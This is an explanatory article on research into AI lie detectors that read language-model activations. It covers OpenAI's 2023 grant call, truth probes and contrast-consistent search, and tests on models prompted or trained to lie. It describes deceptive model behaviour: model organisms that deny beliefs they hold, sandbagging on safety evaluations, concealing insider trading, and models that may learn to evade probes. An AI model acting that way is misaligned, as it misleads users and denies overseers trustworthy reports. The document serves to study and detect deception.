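# OpenAI's 2023 call for an AI lie detector built on model internals

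## What the grant call asked for, and why it looked inside the model

An AI lie detector would identify when an AI model presents as true something it internally represents as false. Most work on such detectors concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, computes with them, and produces its answer from the result. Anyone who runs the model can record those numbers, and researchers hope to find signs in them of what the model represents as true, regardless of its answer.

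On 14 December 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, offered $10 million for research on this question and others about the safety of AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants did not need previous experience in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI's page for applicants set the deadline at 18 February 2024.

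OpenAI listed interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, among its priorities, alongside two approaches to supervising very capable models. Under that heading, it asked how people can understand model internals and whether they can use this understanding to "e.g. build an AI lie detector". The lie detector was one example of how such understanding might be used. The announcement set no accuracy target or test for it, so anyone judging how far research has answered the call must choose their own standard.

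### Where human feedback runs out

The grants grew out of a plan that OpenAI had published five months earlier. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

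The difficulty was that OpenAI made its chatbots behave with a method that depends on human judgment, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. If a model writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, to use the grant call's example, raters cannot reliably tell whether the code is safe to run. Their ratings then carry little information about safety, and may reward code that merely looks safe.

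Leike discussed the same problem with the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. OpenAI wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as able as a human one, and hand it nearly all of the work. Leike said people would need to know "will it lie to us?", because the system would be doing far more than anyone could look at.

A lie detector might let people check a model's claims about code they can't check themselves. Suppose someone asks a model whether the million lines of code it wrote contain a backdoor, a hidden way in for an attacker, and it answers no. Checking that answer would take a reliable reading of whether the model represents its "no" as false, but no understanding of the code. Such a reading would fit OpenAI's 2023 plan to validate models by automating the search for "problematic internals" as well as bad behaviour, and to test the whole procedure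 on deliberately misaligned models. Even a working detector would miss a backdoor that the model itself had overlooked, because the "no" would be a mistake rather than a lie.

### Activations, directions and probes

A model's *activations* are the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. A large model computes thousands of numbers for each word at each of dozens of layers, but three are enough to show the principle. For example, a model might have the following activations at the end of four short statements.

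| Statement | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (3, 1, 2) | −1 |
| Rome is in Italy | (2, 4, 1) | −1 |
| Paris is in Japan | (1, 1, 4) | 3 |
| Rome is in Peru | (0, 4, 3) | 3 |

The two true statements average (2.5, 2.5, 1.5) and the two false ones average (0.5, 2.5, 3.5). Subtracting the true average from the false one gives (−2, 0, 2), or (−1, 0, 1) after halving. This is a *direction*, a line through the space of activations along which one property varies, here from true to false. The middle number is zero because it represents the city, which is the same in the true and false versions.

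A statement's score is found by multiplying each number in its activation by the matching number in the direction, then adding the results. For "Paris is in Japan" that is (−1 × 1) + (0 × 1) + (1 × 4) = 3. Both false statements score 3 and both true statements score −1, so a cutoff of 1 separates them. The direction and the cutoff together make a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's activations and outputs a score for some property. If "Oslo is in Chile" produces the activation (1, 7, 3), the probe outputs 2, which is above the cutoff, so it classifies the statement as false.

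Both true statements name European countries, and neither false one does. The direction may therefore mark "outside Europe" rather than "false", and the four examples can't settle which. If it marks "outside Europe", the probe will get "Cairo is in Egypt" wrong. A real model also may not represent truth along a line at all. According to *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, Chris Olah's interpretability team at OpenAI made three claims in 2020 that were speculative at the time, one of which was that features in a network correspond to directions.

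### Lies, mistakes and roles

Even a perfect probe for what a model represents as false would not be a lie detector. A *lie* here is a statement that the model represents as false and presents as true. Suppose a chatbot writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If the model learned the wrong capital in training, it represents the sentence as true and has made an honest mistake. If the user asked for a scene with a tourist who gets his geography wrong, the model may well represent the sentence as false, but it is a character's line and misleads nobody. The chatbot has lied only if the user sincerely wants to know the capital and the model answers Sydney while representing Canberra as the capital. A fact-checker would mark the sentence wrong in all three cases. The probe would correctly leave the honest mistake unflagged, but it would flag the tourist's line as well as the lie.

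Researchers differ on what counts as lying or deception. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, a survey of the field, notes that some work on lie detectors requires an intent to deceive, while other work requires only that the model state something it believes is false. Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's philanthropy, first describes deception in its 2026 request for proposals as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or as the best action. It then includes selective omission, misleading confidence and evasiveness as well. A model can omit information or evade a question without writing a false sentence, so a probe that detects only falsehood would miss those behaviors.

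### Two routes into the model

OpenAI lists Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, first among the contributors to the grant call. He wrote on his blog, For Our Posterity, that he was "excited to have made this happen". In June 2024, after leaving the company, he explained why he thought a lie detector was feasible. The explanation appears in *Superalignment*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. The argument is his own and came after the call, so it can't be taken as the reasoning behind OpenAI's two questions.

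One of the two routes Aschenbrenner described was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the whole network from the bottom up. He admired this work but called it an "ambitious moonshot", and feared that for superhuman systems it would prove as intractable as reverse-engineering the human brain. Even a good inventory of the model's concepts, which sparse autoencoders aim to provide, would not be enough, because several items in it might look like truth. One could stand for what the model knows, another for what a particular human would think, and another for what the raters want to hear. Without labels, nobody could tell which was which.

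"Top-down" interpretability tries to locate one piece of information in a model without fully understanding how the model processes it. Aschenbrenner put the lie detector in this category. Researchers would find the parts of the network that "light up" when the model lies, and then monitor them. He thought this approach was a lot more tractable, though with weaker guarantees. Probing a model's learned representations is also a top-down method, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, also classes it that way.

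He cited several results. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) had found a "truth direction" without labelled examples. A technique called ROME had located where a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and edited it so that the model put the tower in Rome. Representation engineering and inference-time intervention, which read and alter activations, had in his view detected lies and hallucinations. These results made him "increasingly bullish" that researchers could build something like an AI lie detector without fundamental breakthroughs in understanding neural networks.

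The evidence is more mixed than the forecast. ROME shows that people can find and change a stored fact, but not that they can tell whether a model is being candid about it. Aschenbrenner himself raised the largest doubt in a footnote, where he said that most of these techniques rely either on ground-truth labels, which require a supervisor who knows more than the model, or on luck in how they generalize. Researchers train a probe on statements that people can label, like the ones about Paris and Rome, and want to use it on statements that people cannot, like the one about the backdoor. The whole proposal depends on whether a direction found on the easy statements still means "false" on the hard ones. CCS was attractive because it seemed to need no labels.

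He also warned against using interpretability tools to train the models they monitor. If training penalizes a model whenever a probe flags a lie, the model may stop lying, or it may go on lying in a way the probe misses.

An easier source of evidence is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models now write out before they answer. Aschenbrenner expected it to make egregious failures relatively easy to catch for as long as models kept writing it. But models sometimes invent their written reasoning after the fact, and he doubted that superintelligent systems would still think in English. OpenAI later took much the same view in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, calling chain-of-thought monitoring "immediately useful" and full reliance on it "brittle". These limits are a fair reason to read the model's activations as well.

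### What became of the grants

OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 proposals, according to a University of Virginia press release, *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems* (2024). If OpenAI gave out the whole $10 million, the average grant was $200,000. OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of the awards, so it is unknown how much of the money went to interpretability or to lie detection.

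Kenneth Li, a Harvard researcher who had earlier co-written the work on inference-time intervention, was a grantee, and two papers from 2024 credit the grant in their acknowledgements. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* is about how well chatbots stick to their instructions over a conversation. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* is closer to what the call asked for. The researchers trained linear probes on the activations of a chatbot version of Meta's Llama 2 to read the gender, age, education and socioeconomic status that the model attributed to its user. They showed the readings to users on a dashboard and let them change the values. When one participant who had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives set his socioeconomic status to "low", the chatbot gave him an eight-day one.

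A lie detector would use the same kind of probe to read a different property. The dashboard makes it plausible that a chatbot holds readable information that affects its answers but that it never puts into words. The evidence is modest because it comes from a single model, probes trained on synthetic conversations, and a test of the dashboard on a small, highly educated group. A model also has no particular reason to hide its guess about a user's age.

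OpenAI dissolved the team behind the call in May 2024, before the grantees had results. Sutskever and Leike were leaving, and the remaining staff of about 25 moved to other groups. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power...*, cited half a dozen sources who said the team had never received anything close to the promised computing power; OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. Some of the team's interpretability work continued after it was dissolved. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) thanks Leike and Sutskever in its acknowledgements for creating the conditions for the research, and another colleague for supporting it after they left. In its review of 2025, Arb Research still listed interpretability among OpenAI's safety teams but found no named successor to Superalignment. When OpenAI (2026) announced a new fellowship for outside safety researchers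 in April 2026, it did not name interpretability as a priority area, though the list was open-ended.

### Who funds the question now

Much of the money for outside work on lie detection now comes through other institutions. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund had reached £27 million and that the institute had picked its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications. OpenAI is one of the backers, with $7.5 million, and says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it has no influence on which projects the fund selects.

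UK AISI's *Interpretability*, the project's research agenda on the subject, lists lie detection as its first problem, with questions much more specific than OpenAI's two. The institute asks whether there is any mechanism a model must use to lie, so that monitoring it would catch every lie. It also asks whether researchers can distinguish an intent to deceive from mere falsehood, and the model's own belief from its representation of what the user believes. Other questions are whether detectors that work on weak models also work on stronger ones, and whether reading activations while interrogating the model would work better than either method alone. The institute said that it knew of no earlier work on combining the two.

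Schmidt Sciences, which also backs the Alignment Project, invited proposals until 26 May 2026 for projects of $300,000 to $1 million lasting one to three years. It called supervised probing the best current method for detecting deceptive behaviour, but acknowledged that no universal detector exists. Unlike the 2023 announcement, it required a successful tool to outperform baselines that have no access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it. These baselines include black-box methods, which see only the model's text. A probe that catches 95% of lies would therefore fail if a second model, reading only the transcript, caught 96% with no more false alarms.

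## Theory: can truth be found inside a model without labels?

A probe trained on labelled statements like "Paris is in Japan" may not work on statements nobody can label, like "this code contains no backdoor". The alternative is to find truth inside the model without using labels.

Even where people can supply labels, the labels can be wrong, because they record what the labeller thinks. Levinstein and Herrmann point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that one dataset of scientific statements for training probes includes the claim that humans have five senses, which is a common belief but not clearly true. On data like that, a probe that detects whether most people believe a statement can score higher than one that detects whether it is true.

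### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues based contrast-consistent search (CCS) on the rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. They expected few other features of a model's activations to satisfy this rule, so a probe that satisfies it should be detecting truth or something close to it.

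To apply CCS to the question "Are cats mammals?", researchers write it twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They run the model on both texts and record its activations at the end of each. They repeat this for hundreds of questions to get one set of "yes" activations and one set of "no" activations.

Every text in one set ends in "Yes" and every text in the other ends in "No". To remove that difference from the activations, the researchers normalise each set separately by subtracting that set's average activation from every activation in it. The main difference left within a pair should be that one answer is true and the other false.

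They then train a probe, p, that turns an activation into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own it would permit a useless probe that outputs 0.5 for everything, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Three possible outputs for a single question give these losses:

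| p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | (0.1 − 0.1)² = 0 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last pair has the lowest loss, but it gives the wrong answer to "Are cats mammals?" The reverse pair, 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No", has the same loss. So CCS can sort answers into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues tried treating each group as the true one and kept the more accurate result, which requires labels and means that no CCS probe can score below 50%. They also describe a way to identify the true group without labels, at least in principle, using statements joined by "and".

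They tried CCS on six language models and ten datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. It answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average. Asking the models directly, after adjusting for their bias towards particular answers, gave 67.2%. Both averages leave out one model that had already trained on nine of the ten datasets. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so the activations held a good deal of information that CCS didn't extract. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, so it probably hadn't just picked up a quirk of product reviews.

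One experiment by Burns and colleagues comes close to lie detection. They put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping the model would imitate the errors. Most models were unaffected, but when UnifiedQA was asked directly, its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The researchers note that correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. The result therefore may not show that the model still represented the right answers while giving wrong ones. They did not test CCS on a model that was actively lying, because they knew of no set-up for doing so.

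### Any yes-or-no property fits

A year later, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google challenged the central assumption that few features besides truth satisfy the rule. They proved that every yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly. For example, let h be 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 if not. A probe with p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h then has zero CCS loss.

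- The first term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.
- The second term is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

A probe that answers "Yes" to every question that mentions an animal and "No" to all others has a CCS loss of zero, the lowest possible, so CCS gives no reason to prefer a probe that tracks truth.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the proof establishes only that such probes exist as mathematical functions. A simple probe reading real activations may not be able to compute them, and training may not find them. Which property CCS finds in practice depends on which is most prominent in the activations. Burns and colleagues had some evidence that truth is prominent. They used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences between "yes" and "no" activations varied most, and got 70.1% accuracy. But this method ignores the logic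 of negation. If it does almost as well as CCS, that logic is probably not what makes CCS work. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the two methods agree more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

One experiment tested how CCS behaves when something other than truth is prominent in the prompts. It used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and a set of film reviews, with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Of 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values, a substantial number separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts with perfect accuracy.

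Real datasets don't have the word "banana" planted in them, so the next experiment used an opinion as the distraction. The prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her a randomly chosen opinion on whether the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's actual sentiment. In another test, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism, but didn't state her view on the question being tested. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics.

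The Alice results are less conclusive than they look. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that when the prompt states her opinion, a probe could score well just by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. An instruction-tuned version of another model gave a similarly clear result only when Alice repeated herself emphatically. Still, anyone who uses CCS needs a reason to think that truth is the most prominent thing in the activations, and the loss doesn't provide one.

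*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested probes on models trained to give wrong answers when a particular name appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on the models' middle layers, using examples with truthful answers, also worked on examples with untruthful ones. Some of these probes were trained without labels, so unlabelled methods can find something like truth under favourable conditions. When a problem has no answer key, it is unclear how anyone would know whether the conditions were favourable.

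### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann, two philosophers, found that negation can make probes fail even when nobody has inserted a distraction. They first tested probes trained on labels, using Meta's LLaMA 30b model. The probes classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly, but only 37% to 41% of negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to between 53% and 60%.

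CCS did no better, with accuracy between 50% and 57%, although its loss was close to zero. On the model's last layer, the probe gave plain sentences an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it was detecting the word "not". Normalisation should have removed this difference but didn't.

Levinstein and Herrmann conceded that a better normalisation probably exists and that more negated examples would probably improve the labelled probes, but they had a more general objection that would apply even after both fixes. Suppose a probe detects whether a statement is "true and commonly believed". The opposite is "false or not commonly believed", and the probabilities of the two add up to 1, just as they do for truth and falsehood. The same holds for any other property in place of "commonly believed". Requiring a probe to obey every law of probability would rule out some of these probes but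 would not single out the one that tracks truth.

### The model's belief or a speaker's

Beliefs are especially easy to mistake for truth in a search based on consistency, because a person's beliefs are roughly consistent too. A model trained on internet text has to predict what many different people will write, and representing what each political group, culture or famous person believes would help it do that. Farquhar and colleagues therefore doubt that adding more consistency rules to CCS would be enough, since the rules might exclude a feature that tracks the word "Banana" but would not exclude one that tracks Alice's opinion.

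Burns has suggested that only a few features would look like truth, so people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be a great many. Even two would be a problem if, as Aschenbrenner feared, one represented what the model knows and the other what a human would say. The two would match on simple facts, such as Paris being in France, but differ on questions like the one about the backdoor, where no one has the answer needed to choose between them.

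A model may not have a single set of beliefs to find. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* trained Qwen3-32B on documents stating that Qwen3 believes some falsehood. Afterwards, the model acted as though it believed the falsehood when the prompt identified it as Qwen3, but not otherwise. The effect was smaller for beliefs that would harm the user. At least for these falsehoods, the belief belonged to the model's usual character.

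von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, put the worry to a large test. They had three models, of up to 70 billion parameters, play 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. They collected 8,916 answers, half from the characters and half from the ordinary assistant. Then they applied eight earlier probes, all of which rely on labels or on prompts for opposite behaviour rather than on CCS.

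They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant normally says, even if the character it was playing would believe the answer. This definition is broader than the one used so far, which excludes an actor's lines because they mislead nobody. They chose it because a falsehood may harm the user who reads it, whatever the reason for it.

On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes at first had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random lie as more dishonest than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But every lie came after a prompt that assigned a character, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther", and every honest answer came after the standard assistant prompt. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by recognising the prompt. To rule this out, the researchers put both the lies and the honest answers after the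 character's prompt and measured again.

| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, plain and negated, in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts following instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
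| Simple facts, plus orders to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last column comes from a test in which truth and obedience conflict. The model is asked for 7 + 6 and told to put the answer in square brackets. "(13)" is correct but breaks the rule, while "[11]" follows the rule but is wrong. A score of 0.105 means the probe ranked the obedient wrong answer as more truthful in about nine comparisons out of ten. Models normally tell the truth because training rewards it, so honesty and obedience go together in ordinary data, and a probe meant to detect honesty can easily detect obedience instead.

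This is a somewhat different fault from the one Farquhar and colleagues predicted. In another test, the prompt gave the model a character who privately holds a false belief ("Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13") without telling the model to voice it. Four of the earlier probes scored 0.99 or higher, so they were not just detecting the character's beliefs. Obedience can't fully explain the fault either, because on Gemma 4, a newer model from Google, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all the special tests and still scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues don't know what else caused the low score.

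Their own probe did far better because its training data included cases where the prompt orders a wrong answer, so that the true answer and the obedient one differ. Its perfect score on the obedience test was expected, since they built the data for that purpose. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is more impressive, because it had trained only on city locations, Spanish translations and the symbols of chemical elements. So a probe trained with well-chosen labels can often tell the assistant's usual view from a character's.

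The test can't separate the assistant's usual view from the human consensus, because the researchers discarded every question on which the assistant disagreed with the accepted answer. On the remaining questions, a probe for "what an educated person would say" would do just as well as a probe for what the model represents as true.

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on the character they play. A probe built on the assistant's activations may therefore become less accurate as the model plays characters less like the assistant, which is when a detector would be most useful.

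### What would make it a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann reject some critics' argument that language models have no beliefs because they only predict the next word. They argue that keeping track of what is true might be a good way to predict words, and that whether models do this is a question for experiments. But they also deny that an accurate probe would settle the question. They imagine a man who makes excellent stock market forecasts by reversing everything his uncle says, because the uncle is always wrong. Those forecasts are not what the uncle believes, since he buys shares based on his own bad predictions.

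On an account that follows the philosopher Harding, a pattern of activations must meet three conditions to represent truth. It must carry information about what is true, the model must use it to do its task, and it must be capable of being wrong. Most research on probes has measured only the first condition. There is some evidence for the second. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites earlier work on inference-time intervention, in which pushing activations along a truth direction made models' answers more truthful.

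Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, directly tested whether models use what truth probes detect, and got a much less favourable result. Ghosh asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. They affirmed 41% to 89% of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' scores for these falsehoods also shifted towards "true".

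Removing those truth directions from the activations reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. If the models' answers had depended on the directions, removing them should have undone most of the effect. Ghosh then tried a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect, so the answers depended mostly on something else.

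A detector can be useful without reading the cause of an answer. But if the answer comes from a part of the model's computation that the detector doesn't read, there is less reason to trust that the reading will stay correlated with the answer in a new situation. The shift in scores towards "true" is a more immediate problem, and it may be compatible with the high AUROC that von Klinski and colleagues reported, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a persona raises the scores of true and false statements alike, their order can stay the same while false statements rise above a cutoff chosen for the ordinary assistant and are classified as true.

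Ghosh's work is a short post on the forum LessWrong. Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect in these model families but less sure of the mechanism. Ghosh tested only linear probes, so a representation of truth that such probes can't read could still carry the persona's answer.

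## Controlled experiments: detectors tested on models made to lie

A probe that detects lies, and not just false statements, needs examples of a model lying. The easiest way to get them is to tell a model to lie.

### Opposed prompts

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, paired the same text with two instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest. They recorded a chat model's activations at each word of the response under both instructions and subtracted one set from the other. Since the words are identical, the differences should mostly reflect the instruction. They then used principal component analysis to find a direction from these differences, which typically takes between 5 and 128 examples. New text is scored along this direction in the same way as "Paris is in Japan" was.

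Their best-known result is about truthfulness and comes from a variant of the method without opposed instructions. They showed Llama 2 models questions with possible answers and prompted them to consider how truthful each answer was. They tested the resulting direction on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Choosing the answer the model found most probable gave 32.3% accuracy, averaged over three model sizes, while choosing by the direction gave 57% to 61%. But asking the models to rate each answer's truthfulness in words gave 47.2%, so about half or more of the gain didn't require access to activations.

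Zou and colleagues concluded that the models often knew the right answer and were being dishonest. This goes beyond the evidence, because a model that assigns high probability to a popular misconception may only be predicting what people write. They also used an honesty direction to flag lies in invented scenarios, such as a student with a D− who tells the teacher it was a B+. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites a later investigation which found that classifiers of this kind catch most lies but also flag a lot of innocent text, such as science fiction.

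In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues developed the method into a probe that many later studies have used as a benchmark. The probe, described in *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, is often named after Apollo Research, where they did the work. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then presented it with facts such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" as its own words. As Natarajan and colleagues explain, the probe doesn't use the last few words of each fact. Its input stops at "The blue whale is the...", before the sentence turns out true or false, so it has to detect the intention to deceive. The probe is a logistic regression, which learns from the labelled examples how much weight to give each number in an activation.

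The tests were very different from the training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) lists two of them, one with a model concealing insider trading and one with a model sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on safety evaluations. The AUROC exceeded 0.96, and at least 96% of lies were reportedly caught, with false alarms on 1% of honest answers.

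When Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?*, they found an error behind that second figure. The released code set the cutoff from the scores of individual words, although the probe classifies an answer by its average score. With the cutoff corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a role-playing test instead of 96%. The error doesn't affect the AUROC, but a probe trained on the same kind of prompts also had a poor AUROC in the persona tests described earlier, once lies and honest answers followed the same prompt.

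### When lies are rare

A detector that catches 95% of lies with a 1% false-alarm rate may still not be accurate enough to monitor a chatbot in daily use. If 1 answer in 10,000 is a lie, then in a million answers the detector would catch about 95 of the 100 lies but also flag about 10,000 honest answers.

| | Answers | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 100 | 95 |
| Honest answers | 999,900 | 9,999 |
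| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. The detector could still serve as a first filter, since it cuts the material for a more demanding check by 99% and misses only 5 out of 100 lies. A larger share of alarms would also be real in an audit, where investigators question a model they already suspect.

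A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good results at a low false-alarm rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on transcripts of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. Unusually, the probe read the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts produced by another, Gemini. The probe therefore detected signs of deception in the text and can't have read Gemini's own beliefs.

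### Which answers are lies?

All of these figures assume that researchers know which test answers are lies. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue that researchers don't know this for the most serious kind of deception, strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Chughtai had also worked on the 2025 linear-probe study.

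They compare a dog with a poker player. The dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. It has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. The poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. One test for telling them apart is whether the behaviour changes when the target becomes sceptical. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user has a certain name is probably more like the dog. A detector that misses those answers may be a bad one, or it may be good at detecting strategic deception and correctly ignore a reflex.

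Prompting a model to deceive creates further problems. The model may be playing a part in a fiction, or the prompt can change what the model believes, so that an apparent lie is sincere. Researchers can avoid having to decide whether a deception is strategic by looking for any statement the model believes is false, but they still have to establish what it believes.

Later work suggests that labeling lies reliably is hard in practice. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 answers by asking models questions neutrally and then again under pressure. When GPT-5 checked the labels with full information about each case, about 25% changed. With that much disagreement, a detector could score 0.75 because it is weak or because many of the labels are wrong.

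### Asking "Did you lie?"

Cooney, Africa and Irving of UK AISI tried to produce lies with better evidence that the model believed otherwise. They used model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault. They judged that none of the seven existing families they examined came with strong enough evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Many used Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself even without such training. The ordinary version gave false confessions in answer to four of 22 yes-or-no questions about its goals and training, including one about whether it had a hidden objective.

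Cooney and colleagues made 13 model organisms of their own, covering seven hidden behaviours, from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. For each behaviour, they instructed the model to act it out, collected its reasoning and answers, and then trained it on lightly edited versions with the instructions removed. One organism assumes that every user is a woman. If a user asks whether it knows their gender, it reasons that it does know but should deny it, then answers that it has no information.

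To check that a model held the belief it denied, they kept only transcripts where the belief appeared in the written reasoning. They also set new tasks that depend indirectly on the belief, such as translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective changes with the speaker's gender. The gender organisms acted on the belief in 60% of such cases on one Qwen model and 78% on the other. An organism that underperforms on English maths questions reasoned about doing so on 94% of new ones. This is better evidence than there was for most earlier organisms, though it doesn't prove that the belief is active each time the model denies it.

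For comparison, the researchers also prompted 31 models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia that they answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They tested four detectors on both kinds of lie:

- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the conversation and the chain of thought and rated its confidence that the model had lied.
- The Apollo probe was a version of the 2025 linear probe, retrained for each model.
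- The "Did you lie?" probe read activations at the model's answer to that question.
- The "unrelated questions" classifier used the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 yes-or-no questions that had nothing to do with the lie.

To train the "Did you lie?" probe, Cooney and colleagues asked models which country a famous city is in, then asked whether they had lied. They told the models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. An honest model and one that denies its lie both answer "No" to the second question, so the probe can't rely on the word alone and has to find a difference between a true "No" and a false one.

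The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The judge's scores for prompted lies are for the two Qwen models before they were made into model organisms, and the other figures are medians.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Model organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought judge | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.82 |
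| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. On the model organisms, the Apollo probe classified answers barely better than guessing, although its AUROC was 0.75. It often scored a lie above an honest answer, but the researchers had set its cutoff using ordinary chat, and that cutoff did not suit the model organisms.

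Cooney and colleagues also gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender instructions as a prompt, without training it on them. The Apollo probe still scored 0.5, so it doesn't detect this kind of denial at all. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that its drop came from the training rather than the subject of the lie.

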